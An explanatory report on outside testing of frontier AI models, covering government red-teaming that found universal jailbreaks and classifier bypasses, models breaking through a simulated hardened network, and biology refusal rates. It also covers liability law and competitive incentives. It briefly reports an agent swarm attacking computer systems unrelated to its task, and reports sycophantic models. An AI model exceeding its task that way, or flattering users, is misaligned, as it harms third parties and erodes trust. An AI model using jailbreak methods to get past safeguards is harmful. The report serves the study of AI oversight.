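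UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. Some of the faults came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which left gaps in its moderation. Teams that each test their own component could easily miss such faults, and OpenAI found UK AISI's testing of the whole product especially useful. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

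Both institutes tested the classifiers Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found several ways to get harmful requests past them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the whole system, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic had given the testers models with every level of protection, from none to full, and let them see the classifiers' scores during testing. It also credits them with showing where its assumptions about possible attackers needed more evidence.

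NIST, CAISI's parent body, confirmed that both companies had made concrete security improvements as a result. All the organisations involved had reason to present the work as a success, but a company inventing good publicity would be unlikely to say that it had to rebuild its defences.

The fixes did not make the safeguards secure. That December, UK AISI said safeguards were improving but it could still get past those of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Some of the faults it found at OpenAI would have been much harder to discover without inside information, so an ordinary attacker could have done less than the number of reports suggests.

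### A network with no planted way in

UK AISI's main test of hacking ability is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI had built the network with a route for models to find.

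UK AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, had no planted route. It simulated the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and followed many standard defensive practices. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). UK AISI expected the range to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

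| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

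The models had some advantages that a real attacker would lack. Their cyber safeguards were off, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the results do not describe the publicly available versions. The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a hardened network than that they can get into one from outside.

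The result supports OpenAI's own risk rating. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity, if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second, to which Zero Energy is relevant, is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

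Another outside test is more relevant to the first criterion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. The case that GPT-6 Astra meets the first criterion therefore looks weaker, though a model has to meet only one.

But OpenAI did not learn from either test that it had a dangerous model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it had already said that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out the Critical level. Constantin dates UK AISI's work on the still unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, and OpenAI rated the model Critical in its system card of 17 November. UK AISI published its results two weeks later. OpenAI may have seen them before the launch, but they seem to have confirmed a judgement that it had largely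 made. That confirmation has some value, because a company's claim that its product is dangerous can also sound like an advertisement for the product's power.

### A week with the biologists

SecureBio's tests show how specialists can compare a model with human experts, which a general AI company would struggle to do. In April 2026 SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days, with OpenAI's separate filter for biological content turned off. GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. The results were less conclusive on tasks that required the model to carry out work, which are probably closer to what someone making a pathogen would need.

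SecureBio later gave GPT-5.6 Sol a mixture of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biological prompts. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts by combining their own refusals with separate filters, so if SecureBio again tested without OpenAI's filter, the public version would refuse more. OpenAI still learned that its model failed to refuse about a third of the requests that specialists thought it should.

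### Finding faults or confirming results?

In these cases, outsiders discovered more by attacking safeguards than by measuring what a model could do, which more often confirmed what the developer already suspected. This makes sense because a developer can estimate a model's abilities from its own tests, but it can't list every way an attacker might get around a filter. So a single outsider can find an attack that a large internal team missed.

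It's harder to know whether the developers would have found the same faults without help. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report weaknesses. Nobody has run the same campaign with and without government testers. Published accounts are also more likely to cover faults that the company has fixed, since describing an unfixed one would help attackers.

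Outside testers miss things too. Amazon researchers reportedly found a workaround for Fable 5's safeguards that outside testers had missed. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the most dangerous attacks may appear only after release, when many more people are trying to find them.

External testing has clearly changed what developers release. The public versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had stronger safeguards because of it. There is much less evidence that it changes when they release. OpenAI says in its 2025 account of external testing that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but it doesn't name a launch it postponed because of one. Apollo Research came closest to a veto when it advised against releasing the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that it tested. Anthropic released a later version and said it had fixed the problem, but Anthropic may never have planned to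 release the early snapshot. GPT-6.2 Astra launched with tight restrictions on hacking help four days after UK AISI finished testing it, but OpenAI had already planned similar restrictions for GPT-6 Astra.

A developer could reasonably want testers to find faults without wanting to delay a release, if it can fix the faults in time. OpenAI's work with UK AISI in 2025 looks designed for this. It began months before GPT-5 came out and wasn't tied to any one launch. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off tests before release. The work also required special engineering that customers would never see. We would expect this from a company that wanted the outside expertise.

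Developers also have commercial reasons to publicize their work with outside experts. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their work with the institutes on the same day. OpenAI listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the results, and wrote that outside analysis builds accountability and trust in its systems. A less commercial reason to publish is to encourage other developers to do the same. Anthropic shared its approach to the nuclear classifier through the Frontier Model Forum so that rivals could copy it.

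A developer that wants outside expertise might also limit some of what evaluators publish, since nobody should publish a working attack before the developer has fixed the flaw. But that concern doesn't explain why a developer would need control over an evaluator's broader conclusions about risk, as OpenAI had over some of METR's.

Even the nuclear work had a commercial side. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership with the NNSA as a way to learn how to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, which would open a market as well as reduce a risk. When Anthropic later sought to expand its work with the Energy Department, it cited the classifier as a past joint project.

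## Does outside testing protect a developer that is sued?

Outside testing leaves a record that a developer looked for faults before releasing its model. If the model later hurts someone, that record could help show that the developer was careful, but it could also show that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

### What a claimant has to prove

Many American lawsuits over accidental harm are claims of negligence. Someone suing a company for negligence has to show that it owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused their injury. The risk of such claims gives companies a financial reason to test thoroughly, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI certification.

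Developers sometimes deny that they had a duty. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. If an earlier test had shown that the model encouraged people who were planning violence, this argument would be harder to make, although the test would not have identified this shooter.

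Outside testing matters most when a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an outside test would cost a developer $500,000, including the delay, and the model has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million. If the test has an even chance of catching the fault in time, it would prevent $1 million of expected harm, so skipping it is careless under Hand's rule. Nobody knows these probabilities for a new AI model, so a court would probably also look at what other developers do.

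Hand had addressed industry custom earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand's court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse skipping outside tests just by pointing to rivals that skip them, and matching OpenAI or Anthropic would not prove that it had tested enough.

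Custom still counts as evidence, though. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) warned in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* that developers may greatly increase their legal exposure if they neglect leading safety practices such as rigorous red teaming. Each developer that starts using outside evaluators therefore makes it a little riskier for the others to go without them.

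### When the report is bad news

An unfavourable report can hurt a developer more in court than no report. Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and can usually subpoena outsiders such as METR. A confidentiality agreement with the evaluator does not override a court order. Once the claimant has a report describing the danger, the developer can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If the developer released the model without fixing the fault, the claimant can argue that it consciously disregarded people's safety, which in California can justify punitive damages on top of compensation.

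A lawyer who cared only about limiting liability might therefore want a narrow test. An evaluator hired to check whether a model helps with biological weapons will probably not write anything about how the model talks to teenagers. The lawyer might also prefer to hire the evaluator directly, so that the company can claim the report is part of its confidential legal advice.

Hiring a tester through lawyers doesn't always keep its report from plaintiffs. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court made the bank hand over Mandiant's report the next year, largely because the bank would have wanted a similar investigation for business reasons anyway. A developer that uses a test to fix its model and write its system card would have much the same problem.

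Avoiding tests altogether is not safe either, because negligence covers dangers that a careful company would have found.

### One accident, three records

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its files. The agent deletes a patient's allergy record, a doctor gives her a drug she is allergic to, and she nearly dies. She sues the developer for negligence.

If no outsider tested the agent, the plaintiff can argue that leading rivals pay for outside tests and that one would have cost little. The developer can point to its internal tests. The plaintiff also has to show that an outside test would probably have found the fault, which is hard to prove because nobody ran one.

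Suppose an evaluator gave the agent 500 similar tasks before release and the agent deleted nothing important. This is good evidence of care, but her lawyers would examine what the test covered. The evaluator may have tested an earlier checkpoint, or not given the agent permission to delete files. Even a perfect score on 500 tasks is consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 170, which could mean many accidents across thousands of hospitals.

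In the third case, the agent wrongly deleted files in 10 of the 500 tasks and the developer released it unchanged. The patient no longer has to prove that a test would have found the fault, and the court can use the report to estimate how often the fault occurs. The developer is worse off than if it had never commissioned the test. But if it had fixed the agent and the evaluator had found no deletions in a second round, the first report would have become evidence of care. Outside testing therefore mainly protects developers that act on the results.

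OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 falls between these cases, because OpenAI had patched the known jailbreaks but UK AISI expected there to be more. OpenAI could argue in court that no developer has managed to eliminate jailbreaks, but the victim of a cyberattack could cite the warning in OpenAI's system card.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known lawsuit about rushed testing concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that Altman brought forward the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI had done a week of testing instead of months.

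In its First Amended Complaint, filed that October, the family also accuses unnamed employees of compressing the tests "in violation of established protocols". The allegation concerns OpenAI's own testing, not its outside evaluators, but it shows how plaintiffs can use a company's safety procedures against it. A developer that promised outside testing and then skipped it would face a similar argument.

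The amended complaint also made testing less central to the case. It alleges that OpenAI twice weakened ChatGPT's rules on suicide to keep users engaged, first in the week before GPT-4o's launch and again in February 2025. A summary of the amendment, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), describes a change in legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Outside testing would be a poor defence against a claim that a company chose to remove its safeguards.

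OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics with the press but said it continually refines its systems to improve safety, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had misused ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Before the lawsuit, OpenAI told the Washington Post that it didn't cut corners on GPT-4o's safety process but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

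No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately. Other claimants were still alleging in June 2026 that it had not, including in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) supports the allegation with an unnamed employee's remark that OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

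OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, reports that more than 100 external red teamers had access to versions of the model from early March, two months before the launch. It also reports that some early testers used language suggesting that they were forming a bond with the model, and that this needed more study. Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024. Both sides could cite this passage, OpenAI to show that it was looking for emotional dependence and the Raines to show that it had seen signs of it.

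### Should passing an audit limit liability?

California considered giving developers a much clearer legal benefit. The first version of SB 813, in March 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Nobody could have won damages for an injury caused by a certified model except in cases of intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee objected that certified companies would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks, and that certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards.

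The bill's author agreed to replace this immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. Later amendments removed the presumption too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Governor Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This adds little for developers, because trial lawyers had told the Senate committee that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The law doesn't require developers to have an audit, and the state has until 2028 to set criteria for auditors. The audits cover a company's internal controls for complying with state law, so they need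 not involve testing an unreleased model.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. These are also compliance audits. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), auditors must describe any material departure from the law. The state attorney general can read their reports, so a developer that ignores such a finding creates evidence against itself.

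Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

### Why care matters less in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury, medically recognised psychological harm or certain kinds of property damage must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to show that the company was careless. (The Raines also bring claims of this general kind, called strict product liability, under California law.)

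A hospital patient in the same position in Europe could therefore win even if the developer had commissioned excellent tests. A test that found no defects might help the developer argue that the agent wasn't defective. It might also support the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although this depends on what was known anywhere, not just at the company. That defence would fail if a report had identified the defect before release.

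The directive also makes it riskier to hide a bad report. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

### Do developers test because they fear lawsuits?

There is almost no direct evidence that developers hire outside evaluators to prepare for litigation. No leading developer has publicly said that it does, and a company would normally keep legal advice on the subject confidential.

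Legal scholars disagree about how much liability can improve safety. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), who argue that there can be no AI safety without a clear liability framework. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that liability could make developers more careful but that current law is too weak, partly because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of such a disaster. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, are more sceptical of product liability in general, arguing that for widely sold products it may add little to the pressure from customers and regulators while costing a great deal in legal fees.

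Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where some patients could not sue for malpractice. Those patients received about 5% less care, measured by spending, with no measurable harm to their health. Fear of lawsuits can apparently lead professionals to do more, including more diagnostic tests, without making anyone safer. But AI developers have hardly any court cases of this kind to learn from, unlike doctors, who have had decades of them.

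The industry's lobbying gives mixed evidence. In a 2025 letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, four business groups asked for audit reports that courts could "evaluate and rely upon", and for auditors to keep company information confidential unless the law compelled disclosure. The groups had clearly considered litigation, yet two of them, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed SB 813 even when it offered near-total immunity, because they disliked its unclear standards and its exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. The final bill no longer offered immunity, but OpenAI supported it, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

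Developers' choice of tests is also hard to explain by the lawsuits they face. In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private claimants filed suits, mostly against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the recent suits concern children or mental health. The most commonly used outside evaluators test for deception, loss of control, and whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company preparing mainly for its existing lawsuits would focus more of its testing on vulnerable users. It might still fear a lawsuit over a catastrophe more, because one could bankrupt it.

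Litigation may have had more influence on how OpenAI handles mental health. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. The lawsuit may have prompted some of this work, but so may the publicity around Adam's death.

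## Do developers test to show that they are safer than their rivals?

A developer can also use outside tests to look safer than its competitors. If enough customers and job candidates care, the competitors may have to accept testing too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "race to the top" and has built much of the company's strategy on it.

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the approach as setting an example and using "market-like forces" to make the rest of the industry follow. The name is a little misleading, because he doesn't mean racing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. One company adopts a burdensome practice, such as letting outsiders examine its models, and still does well commercially. People who value the practice start to prefer that company, and its competitors adopt the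 practice to stop losing them. Published analyses of risk should also help society oversee the industry.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that many of Anthropic's staff joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When such a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

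Amodei is not a neutral source, since he also uses the theory to justify Anthropic's existence. He acknowledges that a company has more influence over its competitors if it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the development of a technology he considers dangerous.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company and called on governments to require other frontier developers to do the same. This suggests that he doesn't expect competition alone to make them follow.

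*Don't rely on a race to the top* explains why developers might not test to show that they are safer than their rivals. Competition can make some companies safer, but that is different from solving what the essay calls the "adoption problem" of making sure that nobody acts unsafely. In the essay's example of competition working, users complain that a model is untrustworthy and the company hurries to fix it. Users are much less likely to notice that a model could help a stranger make a pathogen, so competition should work less well for the dangers that most outside evaluators study.

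### When is a test a credible signal?

Customers can learn something from a developer's decision to be tested only if a careless developer would have refused. Suppose any developer gains 10 from being tested but loses 50 if a bad result is published. A careful developer has a 5% chance of a bad result, so its expected loss is 2.5, less than the gain, and it agrees to testing. A careless developer has a 40% chance, so its expected loss is 20, more than the gain, and it refuses. Customers can then tell that the tested developer is the careful one without reading the report.

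Now suppose developers can pick a lenient evaluator or suppress results, which lowers the careless developer's chance of a published bad result to 8% and its expected cost to 4. Both developers now agree to be tested, so customers can't use a developer's agreement to judge whether it is safer than its rival.

In general, a developer gains from testing if p × c < b, where p is its chance of a published bad result, c is the loss from such a result and b is the benefit of being tested. With the original numbers, any developer whose chance is below 20% gains. The signal can also fail with a strict evaluator if a bad result does the developer little harm. If the loss were 20 instead of 50, the careless developer would expect to lose only 8 and would choose to be tested.

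AI developers generally choose their own evaluators and have some control over what they publish. Anthropic's proposals for legislation include a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Bad results may also do developers little harm. OpenAI itself published UK AISI's unflattering findings on GPT-5.6, so it presumably didn't expect them to hurt it much.

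### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A competitor is unlikely to evaluate a rival's model leniently. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two models designed to reason at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini.

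Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful tasks, but that o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. All the models except o3 were sometimes sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. The Claude models also resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

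Both companies therefore published findings favorable to a rival, which they would have avoided if they had only wanted marketing. But the models were already public, so neither company risked delaying a launch. Each also knew that the other was about to report on its models, which gave it a reason to be tactful. And because they published together, neither gained an advantage over the other, though both could look more open than Google, Meta or xAI.

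Those three didn't join, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have announced a second exchange. If the first exchange had won them many customers or recruits, we would expect them to have repeated it, or a third company to have asked to join.

### Who let evaluators in first

The autumn of 2026 is a better test of whether developers imitate each other, because one company adopted embedded evaluation first and the others had to decide whether to follow. In embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

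| Date in 2026 | Announcement |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators; Sam Altman pledges that OpenAI will have them too |
| 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator |
| 15 October | Anthropic says that six METR staff have started work with access close to that of its own risk team |
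| 5 November | METR publishes an assessment based on its access to Anthropic |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |

Altman's pledge is the best available evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic made an expensive promise in public, and the same day OpenAI, its closest competitor, promised to match it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the pledge as a response to Anthropic's and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

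But OpenAI took two months to deliver, and delivered less than it had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, but the programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's pledge.

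According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. That makes good relations with the government about as plausible a motive as keeping up with Anthropic. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei gave this incident as one of the two reasons for his proposals. Because of the attack, OpenAI might have needed to let outsiders in even if Anthropic had done nothing. Competition therefore explains how quickly OpenAI made its promise better than it explains what the company eventually did.

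Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made a similar pledge by the end of November. They had only eleven weeks to do so, and they may have arrangements that they haven't publicised. METR had examined the risks from AI agents used inside Google and Meta earlier in the year. Still, if Anthropic's example influenced its rivals as strongly as Amodei believes, at least one of them had a good reason to make a public statement.

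### How the AI Safety Index grades testing

Developers can compete on safety more easily if someone grades them. The best-known attempt to do so is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies. The summer edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. External testing is one of six indicators under "Risk Assessment". It has no separate grade, and each expert decides how much weight to give it. For this indicator, the Institute looks at who the evaluators are, how much access they had and how freely they could choose their methods and publish.

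| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk Assessment | Outside evaluators named for the model graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | UK AISI |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Eight firms, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | None |
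| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | None |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | None |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | None |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | None |

Anthropic came top in five of the six subjects, but OpenAI narrowly beat it in Risk Assessment, partly because OpenAI used a wider range of outside testers. One expert wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint". Anthropic argues hardest for competing on safety, yet for Claude Opus 4.7 it named fewer outside evaluators than any of its three nearest rivals. That model was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have saved its evaluators for Mythos Preview, the more dangerous model. The grades also came out before METR's staff moved in.

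Meta's row shows that a long list of evaluators doesn't guarantee a good grade. Even the leaders' C+ is modest, since the panel's marking guide describes a C as partial assessment with "little external input". On a separate indicator, none of the nine developers had disclosed an independent review of its own safety tests.

The Institute can't check most of what companies tell it, so the grades partly reward disclosure. The Institute also has its own agenda. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

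Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute had also graded the previous winter, only Meta improved its overall grade, while OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. If companies were racing to the top, more grades should have risen, though two new indicators, on safety incidents and military work, may explain some of the results. But the Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement.

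Companies can copy each other's cuts to safeguards as easily as their improvements. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, considers what happens when developers judge their own risks against those their rivals already create. If one company lowers its safeguards, many others could do the same at once, or standards could slip so gradually that nobody notices.

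### Do customers or investors reward it?

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days of the company's refusal to give way to the Pentagon. This is the clearest sign of customers rewarding a principled stand, though it had nothing to do with testing. People will apparently switch to a company whose principles they like, at least when the app is free and the dispute is widely covered in the news. An evaluator's report on sabotage or virology seldom gets that much coverage.

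Sales figures can't show whether customers pay for safety, because the three companies with the best safety grades also make some of the most capable models. A business that chooses Claude or ChatGPT may be paying for safety or for capability. There is even less evidence about investors. They have reason to care about lawsuits and bans, but it would be hard to separate the value they place on an outside test from their view of a company's revenue.

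Some of the Future of Life Institute's experts suspect that companies mainly want to appear safe. The Institute reports a charge of "safety-washing", meaning that developers promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. This is the second half of the invented example, where both developers are tested and customers can't tell which was careful. Testing can be useful even if the charge is true, since UK AISI's attacks led to real repairs. But a developer can make those repairs and still exaggerate how much safer it is than its rivals.

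### What car buyers have that AI customers lack

Competition on safety has worked better for cars. Since 1997 Euro NCAP, an independent European programme, has crash-tested new cars under standard conditions and published star ratings. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. The Rover 100 got one star out of four, its sales fell sharply, and Rover soon stopped making it, though it was an old design and might not have lasted much longer anyway.

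No law requires carmakers to seek a safety rating from Euro NCAP, but it can buy a car and crash-test it without the carmaker's permission. AI evaluators can test a model without the developer's permission only after its release. Carmakers also can't choose an easier test. AI evaluators' results are hard to compare because they use different tests on different checkpoints, some with safeguards on and some with them off. Developers' own scores are also hard to compare. For example, on one popular coding benchmark of 500 tasks, OpenAI for a long time reported results on 477, while Anthropic usually ran all 500.

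Safety ratings that buyers can compare also put pressure on companies to publish their results. If car buyers expect to see a rating, they will suspect that a car without one is unsafe, so even a carmaker with a mediocre rating does better to publish it. AI customers have no such rating to expect, so a developer that publishes no outside tests may lose few customers.

A common rating for AI models would still give developers less reason to protect other people than to protect their customers. Euro NCAP had the same problem. People pay for crash protection because it protects them and their families, but carmakers were much slower to improve protection for pedestrians, who don't choose the car that hits them. In 2009 Euro NCAP made its separate pedestrian score part of the overall rating. Like those pedestrians, most of the likely victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered pathogen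 will not be the developer's customers.

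## Do employees and researchers push developers to accept outside scrutiny?

Many people who build AI models care about dangers that customers seldom notice, and these employees are harder to replace than customers. Few people know how to train or safety-test a frontier model, rival companies try to hire them, and anyone who leaves can describe what they saw unless a contract forbids it.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. This showed how much power the staff have, but they used it to reinstate Altman, not to demand more scrutiny. Many also held shares that would have lost value if the company fell apart. A damaging report from an evaluator could also lower the value of those shares, so not all employees gain from outside testing.

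### The resignations of 2024

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models, but he did not ask for outside testers. OpenAI broke up the team and created a board safety committee that included its chief executive, Sam Altman. Leike joined Anthropic.

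The same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had threatened to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this, and Piper then reported that his signature was on the relevant documents. OpenAI soon released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms. The dispute affected outside testing, although nobody involved was asking for it. People who have promised never to criticise a company can't report freely on its models, and evaluators often hire from developers. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she led ARC Evals, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI that October.

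On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms about risk, tolerate open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. These measures would have given outsiders information about a model but no access to test it. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

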